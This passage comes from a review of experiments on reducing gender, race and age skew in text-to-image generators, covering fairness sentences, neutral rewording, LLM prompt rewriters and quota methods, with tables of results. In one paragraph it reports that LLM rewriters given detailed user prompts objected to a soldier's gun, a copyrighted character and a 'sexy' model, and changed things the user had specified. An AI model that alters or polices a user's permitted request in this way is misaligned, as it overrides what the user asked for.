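In *FairCoT*, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2024) found a smaller loss of quality from fairness sentences, which they used as a baseline for their own chain-of-thought method. They measured quality with KID, a distance between the whole collection of generated pictures and a collection of real photographs of people at work, so lower is better. Adding the sentences raised KID from 0.104 to 0.127 for DALL-E, from 0.078 to 0.100 for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and from 0.085 to 0.094 for SDXL-Turbo. It stayed at about 0.077 for Stable Diffusion 1.5. KID doesn't measure whether each picture fits its prompt.

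Bansal and colleagues aimed to study how generators respond to fairness sentences. They state in their limitations section that they do not claim these sentences reduce bias effectively in practice, and their data are better suited to studying the generators' responses than to supporting such a claim.

### Which words do the work

To find out which part of the sentence mattered, Bansal and colleagues removed "irrespective of their gender" from two DALL-E-mini prompts and kept the rest. The original skew returned, with men as police officers and women wearing makeup. The phrase seems to matter, at least in those two cases.

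The phrase's effect is hard to explain from the training data. Bansal and colleagues searched captions used to train such models and found the complete phrase only once. "Irrespective of" was more common, but appeared in captions about leather jackets, parrots and microwave ovens. Six captions contained both "gender" and "makeup", and annotators saw only women in the matching pictures, yet adding the phrase to the makeup prompt made DALL-E-mini generate images of men.

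Word associations explain the wedding results better. In the captions, "culture" appeared with "Indian" 394 times and with "Chinese" 322 times, but with "Western" only 75 times. A generator that has learned these associations would draw fewer Western weddings whenever the prompt contains "culture", whether or not it can represent the idea of diversity.

Fraser, Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi (2023), in *Diversity is Not a One-Way Street*, tested this explanation for skin colour. They added either the full ENTIGEN sentence, ending in "irrespective of skin color", or only the words "skin color" to prompts such as "a photo portrait of a lawyer". They made 12 pictures for each version with DALL-E 2, Midjourney and SDXL, and themselves rated the skin tones on a three-point scale. The two additions had similar effects, so the generators appeared to respond to the keyword more than to the sentence around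 it.

Fraser and colleagues suggest that the keyword works because caption writers tend to mention a feature only when it is unusual. People write "a blue banana" but seldom "a yellow banana". If captions mention skin colour mainly when the person is not white, a model will learn to connect the phrase "skin color" with darker skin. A search for that phrase in LAION-5B returned mostly pictures of darker-skinned people. A search for "gender" returned mostly covers of gender-studies textbooks, which may be why the equivalent gender sentences gave less conclusive results in Fraser and colleagues' initial tests.

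Similarly, in German, "Jurist" means a male lawyer or a lawyer of unspecified gender, while "Juristin" means a female one. Some writers use "Jurist*in" to include everyone. Friedrich and colleagues tested this gender star in MAGBIG and found that adding it could change the person in the image from a man to a woman, but usually not the reverse. They attribute this to the text encoder splitting the word into a masculine stem, a star and a feminine ending. The star seems to have little effect, so the input is almost the same as "Juristin".

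### Diversity or a push in one direction

If a fairness sentence works through such associations, it should shift the mix in the same direction whatever the starting mix. ENTIGEN's skin-colour test could not detect this because all three models scored 1, the maximum skew, on the neutral profession prompts, so any change counted as an improvement.

Fraser and colleagues chose prompts with opposite skin-tone biases. Without an added fairness sentence, the prompts for a wealthy person, a lawyer and a person in a suit produced mostly light-skinned people, while those for a low-income person, a felon and a person in a basketball jersey produced mostly dark-skinned people. A sentence that increased diversity would make skin tones darker in the first group and lighter in the second.

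Instead, the sentence led to darker skin in images from the first group of prompts and increased the over-representation of dark-skinned people in the second. Midjourney had a slight tendency to draw dark-skinned felons, and adding "if all individuals can be a felon irrespective of skin color" made it stronger. The sentence also overcorrected for some prompts in the first group. With Midjourney and SDXL, every lawyer had darker skin once it was added.

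The study is a small pilot, and Fraser and colleagues chose prompts for the strong stereotypes they produced. Still, the pattern was similar across three generators and three pairs of prompts, and the researchers' ratings of skin tone agreed closely (Krippendorff's alpha between 0.82 and 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement).

Newer models show a similar asymmetry for gender. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (Raza, Powers and colleagues, 2025) tested five generators on five occupations, with ten pictures for each neutral prompt and ten for each prompt with added instructions. The instructions called for a single person, diversity of gender and ethnicity "across the batch", no stereotypes and a realistic style. At least two annotators reviewed each picture. The table gives the percentage of women before and after the instructions were added.

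| Generator | CEO | Nurse | Software engineer | Teacher | Athlete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | 70 → 100 | 30 → 29 | 60 → 100 | 70 → 60 | 90 → 71 |
| Imagen 4.0 | 50 → 90 | 100 → 40 | 0 → 90 | 100 → 100 | 40 → 100 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 56 → 33 | 100 → 100 | 0 → 43 | 90 → 100 | 40 → 22 |
| SDXL Turbo | 0 → 60 | 100 → 100 | 0 → 30 | 100 → 100 | 0 → 100 |
| Grok-2 Image | 0 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 0 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 0 → 10 |

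The neutral prompt produced no women in eight of the 25 cases, and the added text produced some in all eight. The neutral prompt produced at least 90% women in nine other cases, and seven of those reached 100% with the added text. The added text therefore did much more to increase the share of women where there were none than to bring men into results that were mostly women.

Averaged over all 25 cases, the share of women rose from 52% to 75%, but the mean absolute deviation from an even split was 0.37 both before and after. Grok-2's CEOs, for example, went from all men to all women, which raised the share of women but left it just as far from an even split.

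Race showed the same pattern. Among pictures labelled Asian, Black or White, the average share of white people fell from 56% to 15%. Equal shares would be 33%, so the skew changed direction and shrank only a little. With the added text, SDXL Turbo produced no white people. Its nurses, engineers and athletes were all Black, and its teachers were all Asian.

The instruction to diversify "across the batch" may have contributed to these uniform results, because a generator that makes each picture separately can't adjust one based on the others. If the words "diversity" and "ethnicity" make a Black nurse the most likely picture, the generator can draw a Black nurse every time.

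### How far ten pictures can go

Raza and colleagues did not test their results for statistical significance. A change from no women in ten pictures to ten is very unlikely to be due to chance, but many of the other changes could be. Some cells seem to contain fewer than ten usable pictures, since ten pictures can't yield shares of 29% or 71%.

Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, roughly shows which changes stand out. If each relevant cell contains ten pictures, seven of the 25 gender changes pass the usual 5% threshold: Imagen's nurses, engineers and athletes, SDXL Turbo's CEOs and athletes, and Grok-2's CEOs and engineers. Of these, only Imagen's nurses and SDXL Turbo's CEOs ended within ten percentage points of an even split. None of FLUX's changes pass, so the fall in its share of female athletes from 40% to 22% is no evidence that the instructions made the imbalance worse.

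The experiment also lacks a control like ENTIGEN's honesty sentence. The added text asked for one person and a realistic style as well as diversity, and Teo and colleagues' test of neutral nouns showed that even replacing "individual" with "person" can greatly change the share of women. The instructions as a whole changed the pictures, but the experiment can't show how much of the change came from the request for diversity.

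### Effects on other attributes

A fairness sentence may also affect attributes that it doesn't mention. In ENTIGEN, annotators found that the first gender sentence lowered Stable Diffusion's skin-colour score for professions from 1 to 0.56, almost as much as the matching skin-colour sentence (0.50). For clothing, the gender sentence raised the score from 0.65 to 1.

Al Sahili and colleagues give a broader view by testing added text as a baseline for their own method. They describe the text only as ethically oriented statements in the manner of ENTIGEN, so the baseline is a loose replication of that work. They used CLIP to label the images and measured normalised entropy, which is higher when the labels are more evenly distributed. For DALL-E, they reported results on two sets of professions, one used to develop their method and one used to test it.

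| Generator | Gender | Race | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E, development professions | 0.56 → 0.84 | 0.38 → 0.67 | 0.68 → 0.70 |
| DALL-E, test professions | 0.99 → 0.87 | 0.89 → 0.65 | 0.23 → 0.29 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.47 → 0.72 | 0.55 → 0.56 | 0.28 → 0.27 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.50 → 0.58 | 0.55 → 0.46 | 0.40 → 0.20 |
| SDXL-Turbo | 0.25 → 0.33 | 0.38 → 0.08 | 0.35 → 0.16 |

The gender split became more even in four of the five rows. Stable Diffusion 1.5's entropy rose from 0.47 to 0.72, which for a single set of pictures would correspond to a change from about 90:10 to 80:20, though entropy does not show which gender was in the majority afterwards. SDXL-Turbo's split barely changed, from about 96:4 to 94:6.

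Race became clearly more even in only one row and less even in three. SDXL-Turbo's score of 0.08 means almost everyone in its pictures fell into the same one of the four racial categories. This fits the all-Black and all-Asian groups that Raza and colleagues got from the same model. The race scores need some caution, because in Al Sahili and colleagues' own check, CLIP's race labels matched human labels on only 70% of the pictures, compared with 78% for gender.

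In the DALL-E rows, neutral prompts already gave an almost perfectly even gender split on the test professions, and the fairness sentence made it less even. A sentence that pushes the mix in one direction can help when a generator is skewed, but it can also introduce a skew when the mix is already balanced. Commercial systems are hard to classify as skewed or balanced because their starting mix varies with the prompt. With neutral prompts, DALL-E 3 drew 64% women on average in Raza and colleagues' test but almost only men in Bonna and colleagues' pictures of career success.

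Fairness sentences worked better when Al Sahili and colleagues asked for three people in each picture. Gender entropy rose in all four generators, for example from 0.57 to 0.77 in Stable Diffusion 1.5. Race entropy also rose in all four, by 0.07 to 0.19. One likely reason is that a picture of three people can itself be diverse, and the generators may have learned to draw mixed groups from captions describing them.

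Even there, ages became less evenly distributed in all four generators, with DALL-E's age entropy falling from 0.89 to 0.63. The results were much worse for more complicated scenes, such as a person with a computer or a child with a dog. For these prompts, race and age entropy both fell to zero in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL-Turbo, meaning that CLIP put everyone in one racial group and one age group. A single age group is expected for a child with a dog, but the prompts don't specify anyone's race.

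### Word order and neutral rewording

The tests in ENTIGEN and those by Fraser and colleagues and Raza and colleagues all put the fairness sentence at the end of the prompt. *Can Prompt Modifiers Control Bias?* (Shin, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence that this is the weaker position. Its experiment used words that name an attribute, such as "female" or "Black", so it isn't a direct test of fairness sentences, but it isolates a problem that any added wording may have.

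The researchers tested Stable Diffusion, DALL-E 3 and Adobe Firefly on base prompts such as "US politician" and "monk", with a modifier placed before or after the base prompt. They made about 50 pictures per prompt with Stable Diffusion and Firefly and aimed for at least 30 with DALL-E 3. They measured how far the pictures departed from what the modifier specified, with lower scores being better.

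| Position of the modifier | Stable Diffusion | DALL-E 3 | Firefly |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the base prompt | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Before the base prompt | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.36 |

Shin and colleagues found that all three generators followed the modifier better when it came first. Order changed the result in 16 of 47 combinations of prompt, modifier and generator. Only three of the 16 involved DALL-E 3, which they used through ChatGPT. ChatGPT expands prompts before the generator receives them, and this may reduce the effect of order. They also asked ChatGPT for grids of nine pictures, which made some of the people hard to classify.

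A modifier added to a prompt can fail completely. For "monk who is Black", Stable Diffusion generated 50 Asian monks out of 50, the same as without the modifier. DALL-E 3 generated three Black monks out of 53, and Firefly generated 26 out of 52. The word "monk" seems to have outweighed an explicit instruction at the end of the prompt. A general statement about fairness is less specific, so it may be even less likely to overcome a strong association.

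Another approach is to replace loaded words with descriptions. In MAGBIG, Friedrich and colleagues did this with occupation names, replacing "an accountant", for example, with "a person who manages finances for others as a profession". In languages with gendered nouns, this also avoids the masculine form that speakers use by default. They tested the descriptions in nine languages on five multilingual generators: MultiFusion, AltDiffusion, MuLan, CogView4 and Lumina2. They evaluated more than 1.8 million pictures, with 100 from each model for each of 3,630 prompts.

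Neutral wording often reduced the skew in Friedrich and colleagues' tests but did not reliably produce an even mix. They call this kind of prompt engineering largely ineffective, which is harsher than their results. On average, the descriptions substantially lowered the mean absolute deviation from an even split, with the largest improvements in French and in AltDiffusion. But every model's deviation remained well above the level expected from chance, and the benefit varied widely between languages and models. In German, the gender star did slightly better than either the masculine noun or the description.

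The descriptions produced fewer close portraits and more scenes of people at work, which matched the occupation name slightly less well, as measured by CLIP. The median number of attempts needed to produce 100 pictures with a visible face rose from 109 to 122 for MultiFusion, from 105 to 118 for MuLan and from 100 to 105 for Lumina2.

In languages that a model had not learned, skew was close to what chance would produce, but the pictures often had little to do with the prompt, and some prompts needed thousands of attempts to yield 100 faces. A low skew score can therefore mean that the generator failed to interpret the words. Long or unusual fairness sentences carry the same risk, so a drop in skew is more convincing when the pictures still show the requested occupation.

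When the prompt used a feminine noun such as the German "Studentin" (female student), the models drew women almost exclusively, even in occupations they normally depicted with men. They could draw a female firefighter, but seldom did when the prompt left gender open.

*BAFIS* (2026) compared English and German prompts on newer models, using MAGBIG's occupational categories. German prompts produced less gender skew than English ones in most categories, but more ethnic skew. This suggests that reducing one skew may leave another in place or make it worse.

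### What people do and how they look

Most of these experiments count who appears in the pictures. *EmergencyBias* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also measures what the people do, in scenes such as a drowning or an apartment fire. It specifies a bystander's gender, age or skin tone and records whether that person helps. Across seven generators, male bystanders helped in 61.5% of pictures and female bystanders in 55.6%. Showing equal numbers of men and women would not change this difference.

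Tang and colleagues compared the ENTIGEN approach with their own method on two open models, FLUX.1-dev and Qwen-Image-2512. Their method learns an artificial token from example pictures in which different groups behave alike. The token reduced differences between groups in how often people helped and in what they did more than the fairness sentence did. This is a reasonable result for newer models, but the comparison somewhat favours the token, because Tang and colleagues trained it to reduce such differences, while Bansal and colleagues wrote their sentences to change who appears.

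General requests for diversity can also fail to correct biases in appearance. In *Artists' Strategies to Circumvent Representational Biases and Censorship in Text-to-Image Generation*, De Groote and Riccio (2026) watched ten artists use Stable Diffusion 3. One asked for "a gay man" and got muscular, undressed figures. He told the generator to "consider the whole world" and "other body types", and later asked for different ethnicities and bodies in proportion to the world's population. The figures remained nude or sexualised. One person's session of at most ten pictures can't provide a failure rate, but his prompts are closer to how people actually write such requests than ENTIGEN's carefully formed sentences are.

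### Where the results agree and conflict

In these experiments, added wording can change who appears, often by a lot, and the size of the change depends on the generator. The wording also sometimes overcorrected. Bansal and colleagues saw Stable Diffusion draw more women than men as police officers, Fraser and colleagues got only darker-skinned lawyers from two systems, and Raza and colleagues got only female CEOs from two. *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) cites work by Wan and Chang that also found overcorrection. No added sentence reliably brought several generators close to equal shares.

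The two studies appear to conflict over whether race or gender responds better to added fairness sentences. Fraser and colleagues found large changes in skin colour but inconclusive ones in gender. Al Sahili and colleagues found that gender usually became more even but race often didn't. The choice of measure explains part of this difference. Fraser and colleagues averaged skin tone, while Al Sahili and colleagues used entropy to measure how evenly people were spread across groups. If adding a sentence changes the output from 12 light-skinned lawyers to 12 dark-skinned ones, the average changes as much as it can, but the entropy stays at zero.

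The reported benefit also depends on the generator's gender balance before the sentence is added. A sentence that pushes the generator toward depicting women looks successful for software engineers, useless for nurses and harmful for a profession that was already balanced. ENTIGEN's 25 professions, Raza and colleagues' five and Al Sahili and colleagues' 20 mix these cases in different proportions, so their averages could differ even if the sentence had the same effect on every generator.

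Results from one generator may not carry over to its successor either. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) compared four generations of Stable Diffusion on 20 occupations and found more gender skew in SDXL than in the older Stable Diffusion 1.5. It used 100 pictures for each occupation and model, spread over five phrasings, which gives a margin of error of about 10 percentage points on an even split. With Raza and colleagues' ten pictures, the margin is about 31 points. ENTIGEN is the only experiment here that compared fairness sentences with unrelated moral ones, and it used nine pictures per prompt.

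## Experiments with rewriting that names who is to be shown

A fairness sentence leaves the choice of person to the image generator, but a prompt rewriter can specify the person by adding words such as "a woman in her sixties" or "a Black engineer". The mix of people in the images then depends on how often the rewriter names each group and how reliably the generator follows the words (see the mixture formula above). The methods tested so far differ mainly in how they choose the group.

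### Preset shares

*PreciseDebias*, by Clemmer, Ding and Feng (2024), describes a program that finds references to people in a prompt and adds demographic attributes in proportions fixed in advance. With equal shares for men and women, "a surgeon in a hospital corridor" would become "a female surgeon in a hospital corridor" half the time. Luo and colleagues object that such methods assume the generator will draw what the prompt describes.

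Luo and colleagues' own system, VersusDebias, corrects the shares using pictures the generator has already made, but its rewriting step is similar. A small language model, trained on 500 example dialogues, picks out the part of the prompt likely to cause a skew, checks whether the prompt already states a demographic attribute, and finds the closest match among 103 occupations. The program then draws one attribute at random from that occupation's list and adds it to the prompt. Because it adds only one, a prompt that gains the word "female" still leaves race and age to the generator.

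### Turning one prompt into four

Peinl (2025), in *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators*, let ordinary language models choose which groups to show. He gave 41 short and long prompts, many taken from earlier studies of bias, to ChatGPT, Claude, Llama and Mistral. For each prompt, the model analysed the likely biases and then wrote four separate prompts to replace the original. This overlaps with chain-of-thought rewriting, but Peinl did not test what the written analysis contributed.

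Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX.1-dev and a version of SDXL, all open image generators, each made one picture from every new prompt. For comparison, they made four from each original prompt, using different random noise each time. Three vision-language models labelled the people, and Peinl averaged their answers and checked unusual values by hand.

The table gives the results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 on 14 occupations, nine of them stereotypically male and five stereotypically female. The last column is the number of occupations in which none of the four pictures showed the under-represented gender.

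| Prompts written by | Women | Non-white people | Older people | Occupations missing a gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User (unchanged) | 39.0% | 25.4% | 6.8% | 12 |
| ChatGPT | 46.6% | 56.9% | 15.5% | 1 |
| Claude | 44.1% | 54.4% | 19.1% | 0 |
| Llama | 45.9% | 47.5% | 9.8% | 7 |
| Mistral | 49.1% | 56.1% | 19.3% | 2 |

The non-white share roughly doubled with every rewriter. Each row covers only about 60 people, but a rise from 25.4% to 56.9% is too large to put down to chance. The share of women changed much less, but it doesn't reflect most of the improvement in gender balance. With the original prompts, eight occupations had no women and four had no men, which partly cancelled out in the total. A generator that showed men and women equally often would still miss a given gender in about one of the 14 sets by chance, and the results with ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral were close to that.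 Llama's pictures had almost the same overall share of women as ChatGPT's, but half of its occupations still had no women or no men.

Peinl's comparison does not control for the effect of rewriting itself. Four different prompts would probably produce more varied pictures than one prompt repeated four times, even if none of them mentioned a demographic attribute. Still, the doubling of the non-white share is hard to explain without the added words, at least for ChatGPT and Claude, whose rewrites often included visible traits.

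### Visible traits and the word "diverse"

The rewriters differed less in their analysis of bias than in the prompts they then wrote. Llama, and often Mistral, described the likely biases well but then asked only for "diverse" people. ChatGPT and Claude more often specified traits a picture could show, such as a person's age, gender or ethnic background.

A description like "an older Black woman" specifies whom to draw, but "diverse" doesn't, because one person can't be diverse. Some rewriters avoided this problem by changing "a photo of X" to "a photo of a diverse group of X". The resulting image can show several kinds of people, but it is a poor response to a user who wanted a portrait.

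Even specific words worked only when the generator could draw what they described. Claude and Llama added a prosthetic leg to the prompt for a ballet dancer. FLUX drew it fairly well, Stable Diffusion 3.5 drew the prosthetic leg but left out the other leg, and the SDXL model drew dancers with two healthy legs. When the prompt specified a "curvy" fashion model, FLUX produced people only slightly less thin than its usual fashion models, while the SDXL model exaggerated their size.

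### Skews the rewriters did not foresee

A rewriter without access to the generated images has to work from assumptions about how the generator is skewed. The generators drew "an emotional person" mostly as a woman, but all four language models varied the emotion, the person's age or their ethnic background and did little about gender. They probably relied on stereotypes common in text, which don't always match what a particular generator has learned from captioned images.

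A rewriter can also reverse a skew. SDXL drew "a thug" as a Black man in all four pictures. With Mistral's rewritten prompts, it drew a white man in all four. With ChatGPT's, it drew a woman in gang-style clothing, a biker, a masked graffiti artist and a hooded man in an alley. Both rewriters removed the original stereotype, but only ChatGPT's prompts produced varied pictures.

Rewriters can't vary every attribute at once in only four pictures. For "a happy couple", ChatGPT made half the couples same-sex, while Claude varied age and ethnicity. The prompt specifies none of these attributes, so neither choice is obviously correct.

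### When the user has already been specific

Peinl also tested five elaborate prompts from Civitai, a website where people share AI-generated images and the prompts behind them. The rewriters handled these much worse than the short prompts. Their output included objections to a soldier's gun, the copyrighted character Doctor Strange and a "sexy" model. Mistral turned a soldier into four female soldiers, and Claude gave a Russian model black skin. One of ChatGPT's prompts emphasized birds so heavily that the SDXL model drew two people with bird heads.

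Some of these changes had nothing to do with demographic skew. The instruction to look for bias seems to have made the language models look for anything objectionable. Peinl suggests telling them not to change detailed prompts. Luo and colleagues use a narrower safeguard, a check for attributes that the user has already stated, but it wouldn't keep the soldier's gun in the prompt.

On Peinl's university server, Llama took about 20 seconds to write the prompts, while generating all four pictures took 14. Phi-4, a much smaller language model, took 0.4 seconds but failed to predict the biases and kept writing "diverse representation" into the prompts. Peinl proposes training a small model on the larger models' rewrites.

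### Listing attributes and drawing from them

FairT2I separates two decisions that Peinl's rewriters made together. A language model lists the attributes the prompt leaves open, and a program samples from that list in proportions the user can set. A second language model then rewrites the prompt to include the result. In the 2026 journal version, which Sakurai and Sato published with Yuki Koyama, Claude 3.7 Sonnet makes the lists and GPT-4o mini rewrites the prompts.

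For "a headshot of a psychologist", Claude listed nine categories, including gender, race, age, clothing, facial hair and the setting. To judge such lists, the researchers asked 25 people to do the same task. Five people worked on each of 100 prompts, half occupations and half general descriptions. For occupations, the five people together named an average of 9.18 categories per prompt, and Claude named 9.06. For the general prompts, the five people together named 10.52, Claude named 8.44, and the average person working alone named 2.76.

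This suggests Claude lists possible biases more thoroughly than one person does. It doesn't show that Claude detects bias accurately, because the test counted possible biases without checking whether the generator was skewed on each of them. The instructions also gave people and Claude the same examples, including "non-binary, female, male". Claude returned exactly that list for 46 of 50 occupations and the group returned it for 29, so part of Claude's consistency may come from copying the example.

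In an earlier version of FairT2I, poorly chosen lists of attributes led to poor pictures. For nurses, DeepSeek-V3's attributes changed race a great deal but left the gender stereotype in place, with very few men and 49.0% of the pictures showing women labelled as multiracial. For the one-word prompt "inspiration", GPT-4o listed gender, race, age and profession, and the resulting pictures no longer conveyed inspiration. Sakurai and Sato blame the examples in the instructions, which led the model to look for the same attributes whatever the prompt.

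### FairT2I's measured results

Sakurai and Sato compared FairT2I with a fairness sentence from ENTIGEN and with Fair Diffusion, a method by Friedrich and colleagues that picks an attribute at random and steers the denoising steps toward it. All three methods used Stable Diffusion 1.5, which made 200 pictures per prompt. Classifiers trained on the FairFace dataset labelled gender and race.

The first test covered 50 occupations, with equal shares as the target. The score uses the same formula as Fairness Discrepancy, so lower is better. For gender, FairT2I reduced the score from 0.206 to 0.012. The fairness sentence reduced it to 0.066, and Fair Diffusion left it almost unchanged at 0.208.

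The score of 0.012 is suspiciously good. With 200 pictures of a single occupation, a perfectly even random draw would score about 0.04 on average by chance. The researchers therefore probably pooled the pictures from all 50 occupations before calculating the score. If so, opposite skews in different occupations could cancel out, and the result doesn't show that each occupation was balanced.

For race, FairT2I lowered the distance from 0.391 to 0.186, barely better than the fairness sentence at 0.200. Mismatched categories may explain part of the remaining distance. Claude often listed "Asian" as one group, for example, while FairFace divides Asian people into several, so drawing equally from Claude's categories can't produce an equal split across FairFace's.

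A second test is more informative because it reports five occupations separately. The target was the make-up of each occupation in US labour statistics.

| Occupation and attribute | Original prompt | Fairness sentence | Fair Diffusion | FairT2I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEO, gender | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Programmer, gender | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Doctor, gender | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
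| Nurse, gender | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Housekeeper, gender | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| CEO, race | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Programmer, race | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Doctor, race | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Nurse, race | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Housekeeper, race | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.20 |

FairT2I came closest to the gender target in every occupation, though it tied with the fairness sentence for housekeepers. It also came closest to the racial target in three of the five occupations, while Fair Diffusion came slightly closer for doctors and nurses. For programmers, doctors and nurses, the fairness sentence moved the racial mix further from the statistics, which fits its tendency to push the mix in one direction whatever the target.

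The researchers also tested FairT2I on general prompts, many of them not about people, using Stable Diffusion 3.5. For each prompt, 20 people scored sets of nine pictures from 1 to 5. The average diversity rating rose from 2.74 for the generator alone, at a guidance scale of 7, to 3.64 with FairT2I. Image quality ratings were about the same, but ratings for how well the pictures matched the prompt fell from 3.86 to 3.68. The raters agreed only weakly with one another, so this small drop is less certain than the gain in diversity.

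### Counting across pictures

Unlike FairT2I, which selects each person independently, DebiasPI, by Bonna and colleagues, makes each choice depend on the earlier ones. For each news headline, DALL-E 3 chooses a group whose quota isn't yet full and makes a picture.

Counting removes the variation that random draws produce. Independent draws with equal odds would match DebiasPI's even split of 50 pictures among nine racial groups only about once in 5,000 batches. This is an advantage for a newsroom editor who needs one balanced set of pictures, which is the use Bonna and colleagues have in mind.

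However, the quotas balance the groups only late in a batch. DALL-E 3's own biases determine which groups appear first, and the program intervenes only when a group's quota is full. In the 50-picture test, DALL-E 3 often chose Black people at first and had used up all six of their places by the 35th picture. Someone who stopped after ten pictures would have seen mostly the effect of the generator's biases. Bonna and colleagues suggest dividing a large batch into smaller ones with the same proportions, so that the quotas take effect sooner.

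The accuracy of the count also depends on the labels. DebiasPI can ask DALL-E 3 which group it has drawn or use a separate classifier to examine the picture. A classifier can catch missed instructions. If a prompt for a woman produces a man, the program counts him toward the target for men and keeps requesting women. DALL-E 3's own report doesn't provide this check. A classifier confirmed the gender split in the batch with a target of 90% women. However, balanced racial labels did not guarantee varied skin tones.

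Asking for equal shares without the count helped only partly. DALL-E 3 drew fewer white people and more Hispanic, Middle Eastern and South Asian people, but Southeast Asian, Indigenous and Pacific Islander people remained under-represented. It could handle only five headlines at a time, so no single request could include all nine groups.

When Bonna and colleagues gave DALL-E 3 a list of races, or of races and genders, 93 of 200 pictures had two panels, showing a person before and after career success. The two panels were supposed to show the same person, but in 14 pictures the skin tone changed, always from darker to lighter. Counting can't detect this problem, and a picture counted as showing two people might look diverse. Bonna and colleagues avoided the problem in later tests by asking for a single person facing forward.

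### Better scenes, familiar people

In *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?*, Barve, Mao and colleagues (2025) tested a looser kind of rewriting and asked people what they thought of the results. They used 100 short prompts, of which 34 were about nationalities, 33 about occupations and 33 about adjectives such as "rude" or "beautiful". DALL-E 3, Midjourney 6.1 and Stability AI Core each made four pictures per prompt. GPT-4o then rewrote each prompt to reduce stereotypes while keeping its meaning, and the generators made new pictures.

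GPT-4o scored the pictures by answering 9 to 12 yes-or-no questions about whether they reinforced a negative stereotype, for example through gender, clothing, objects or the background. The Social Stereotype Index is the share of "yes" answers.

| Prompts about | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationalities | 0.36 | 0.14 | 61% |
| Occupations | 0.35 | 0.11 | 69% |
| Adjectives | 0.37 | 0.18 | 51% |

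The drop is large and appears with all three generators. Its exact size is less certain, because GPT-4o both wrote the new prompts and judged the pictures. Two of the researchers checked 90 sets of pictures and agreed with about 88% of GPT-4o's answers. That implies an error rate of about 12%, which is close to the scores after rewriting. The study also had no control in which GPT-4o added detail without trying to reduce stereotypes.

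The index gives a person's gender no more weight than their clothes or surroundings, and much of the improvement came from the surroundings. The prompt "A photo of a Bangladeshi person" became a portrait of a confident, smartly dressed Bangladeshi person in a city, which described the scene in detail but still did not specify gender or age. Images of a musician still showed a Black man with a guitar, but at a public concert instead of alone in a studio. Dietitians were still all women, and "furious" people were still all men, though more racially varied.

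These failures support Peinl's finding about visible traits. If a rewriter describes a modern office but not the person who works there, the generator fills in that person as it did before. Barve and colleagues recommend combining their method with a separate step that balances the main subject's identity.

The rewritten prompts also removed details that weren't necessarily harmful. Pictures of people of different nationalities more often showed generic city streets, offices and social events, and had fewer local details. For "a photo of a felon", the index fell from 0.77 to 0.33, but the new pictures seemed less related to the subject. Peinl saw something similar with cars from Iraq and Ethiopia, some of which appeared in scenes with nothing specific to either country.

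### What viewers preferred

Barve and colleagues interviewed 17 people in the United States, recruited through Reddit. Each person compared nine pairs of picture sets, with one set in each pair made from the original prompt and the other from the rewritten prompt. Participants favoured the rewritten version in 72 of the 153 comparisons and the original in 66, which is too small a difference to show a preference for either. The other 15 comparisons had no clear winner.

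The interviews help explain the split. Participants often said they wanted diversity but described stereotypes when asked what they expected to see. One imagined a French person near a small café or the Eiffel Tower. Another first said light-skinned, Western-looking women matched their idea of "a beautiful person", then preferred the more varied set after seeing it. Participants also chose pictures because they looked attractive or relatable, even when those pictures were less accurate.

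Preferring the original pictures therefore doesn't mean judging them fairer, and 17 people can't represent users in general. The study does show that measured stereotypes can fall by 50–70% without making the pictures more appealing. Peinl is more optimistic, arguing that four different interpretations of a vague prompt give users a better choice than four near-copies. He found pictures of African houses made from rewritten prompts more attractive and more varied in style, but this was his own impression and he did not test it with users.

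### Quotas written in words

Critics can fairly say that these methods set quotas through the prompt text. Adding "female" to half of the prompts determines how many women will appear, which the user may not have asked for. Equal numbers of women and men can also be a strange goal. Few people would want a generator to show as many women as men among criminals, and Peinl notes that women make up only 18% of people sentenced in Germany.

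The reply is that a neutral prompt already produces a particular mix of people, which nobody chose and users can't easily inspect. Writing down each group's share lets people dispute it and change it easily. FairT2I can switch from equal shares to shares based on labour statistics without retraining, and DebiasPI produced 90% women as readily as an even split.

This reply works for those two systems but not for every rewriter. Peinl's language models chose the shares themselves and did not have to state them. For each set of four pictures, they usually specified two women as doctors, one man as a ballet dancer and at most one woman as a soldier. Peinl found these choices reasonable, since about half of Germany's doctors are women. But even one woman among four firefighters, the smallest number above zero, exceeds the real share in Germany, which is 11% among volunteers and under 3% among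 professionals.

An explicit target can also contain choices that users would miss. Luo and colleagues use worldwide population figures for race and US labour statistics for gender and age, so their target doesn't describe any actual workforce. Sakurai and Sato point out that labour statistics partly reflect unequal access to education and jobs. The case for explicit targets is therefore strongest when users can see the shares, change them and turn the rewriting off, because undisclosed rewriting replaces one hidden mix of people with another.

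## Experiments with chain-of-thought rewriting and self-auditing

Peinl's experiments did not settle whether analysing a prompt's likely biases improves the rewriting. Two other methods depend on this kind of analysis. In FairCoT, a language model reasons about diversity and then writes a separate prompt for each picture. In FairPro (introduced above as Fair-Pro), the language model inside an image generator looks for stereotypes that a prompt might trigger and then rewrites its own system prompt. Prompt rewriting appears almost sufficient in the FairCoT experiments but almost useless in the FairPro experiments.

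### Why reasoning might help or harm

Chain of thought means having a language model write out intermediate steps before its answer, often by telling it to "think step by step". Each step becomes part of the text the model works from, which helps with problems that take several steps. Rewriting a prompt for fairness seems to be such a problem, because the rewriter has to notice what the user left open, recall how generators usually fill it in, and choose something else. *PromptEnhancer* (2025), from Tencent's Hunyuan team, uses chain-of-thought rewriting to make images match their prompts more closely. Its training rewards 24 abilities, such as counting objects and handling negation, but none concerns demographic skew.

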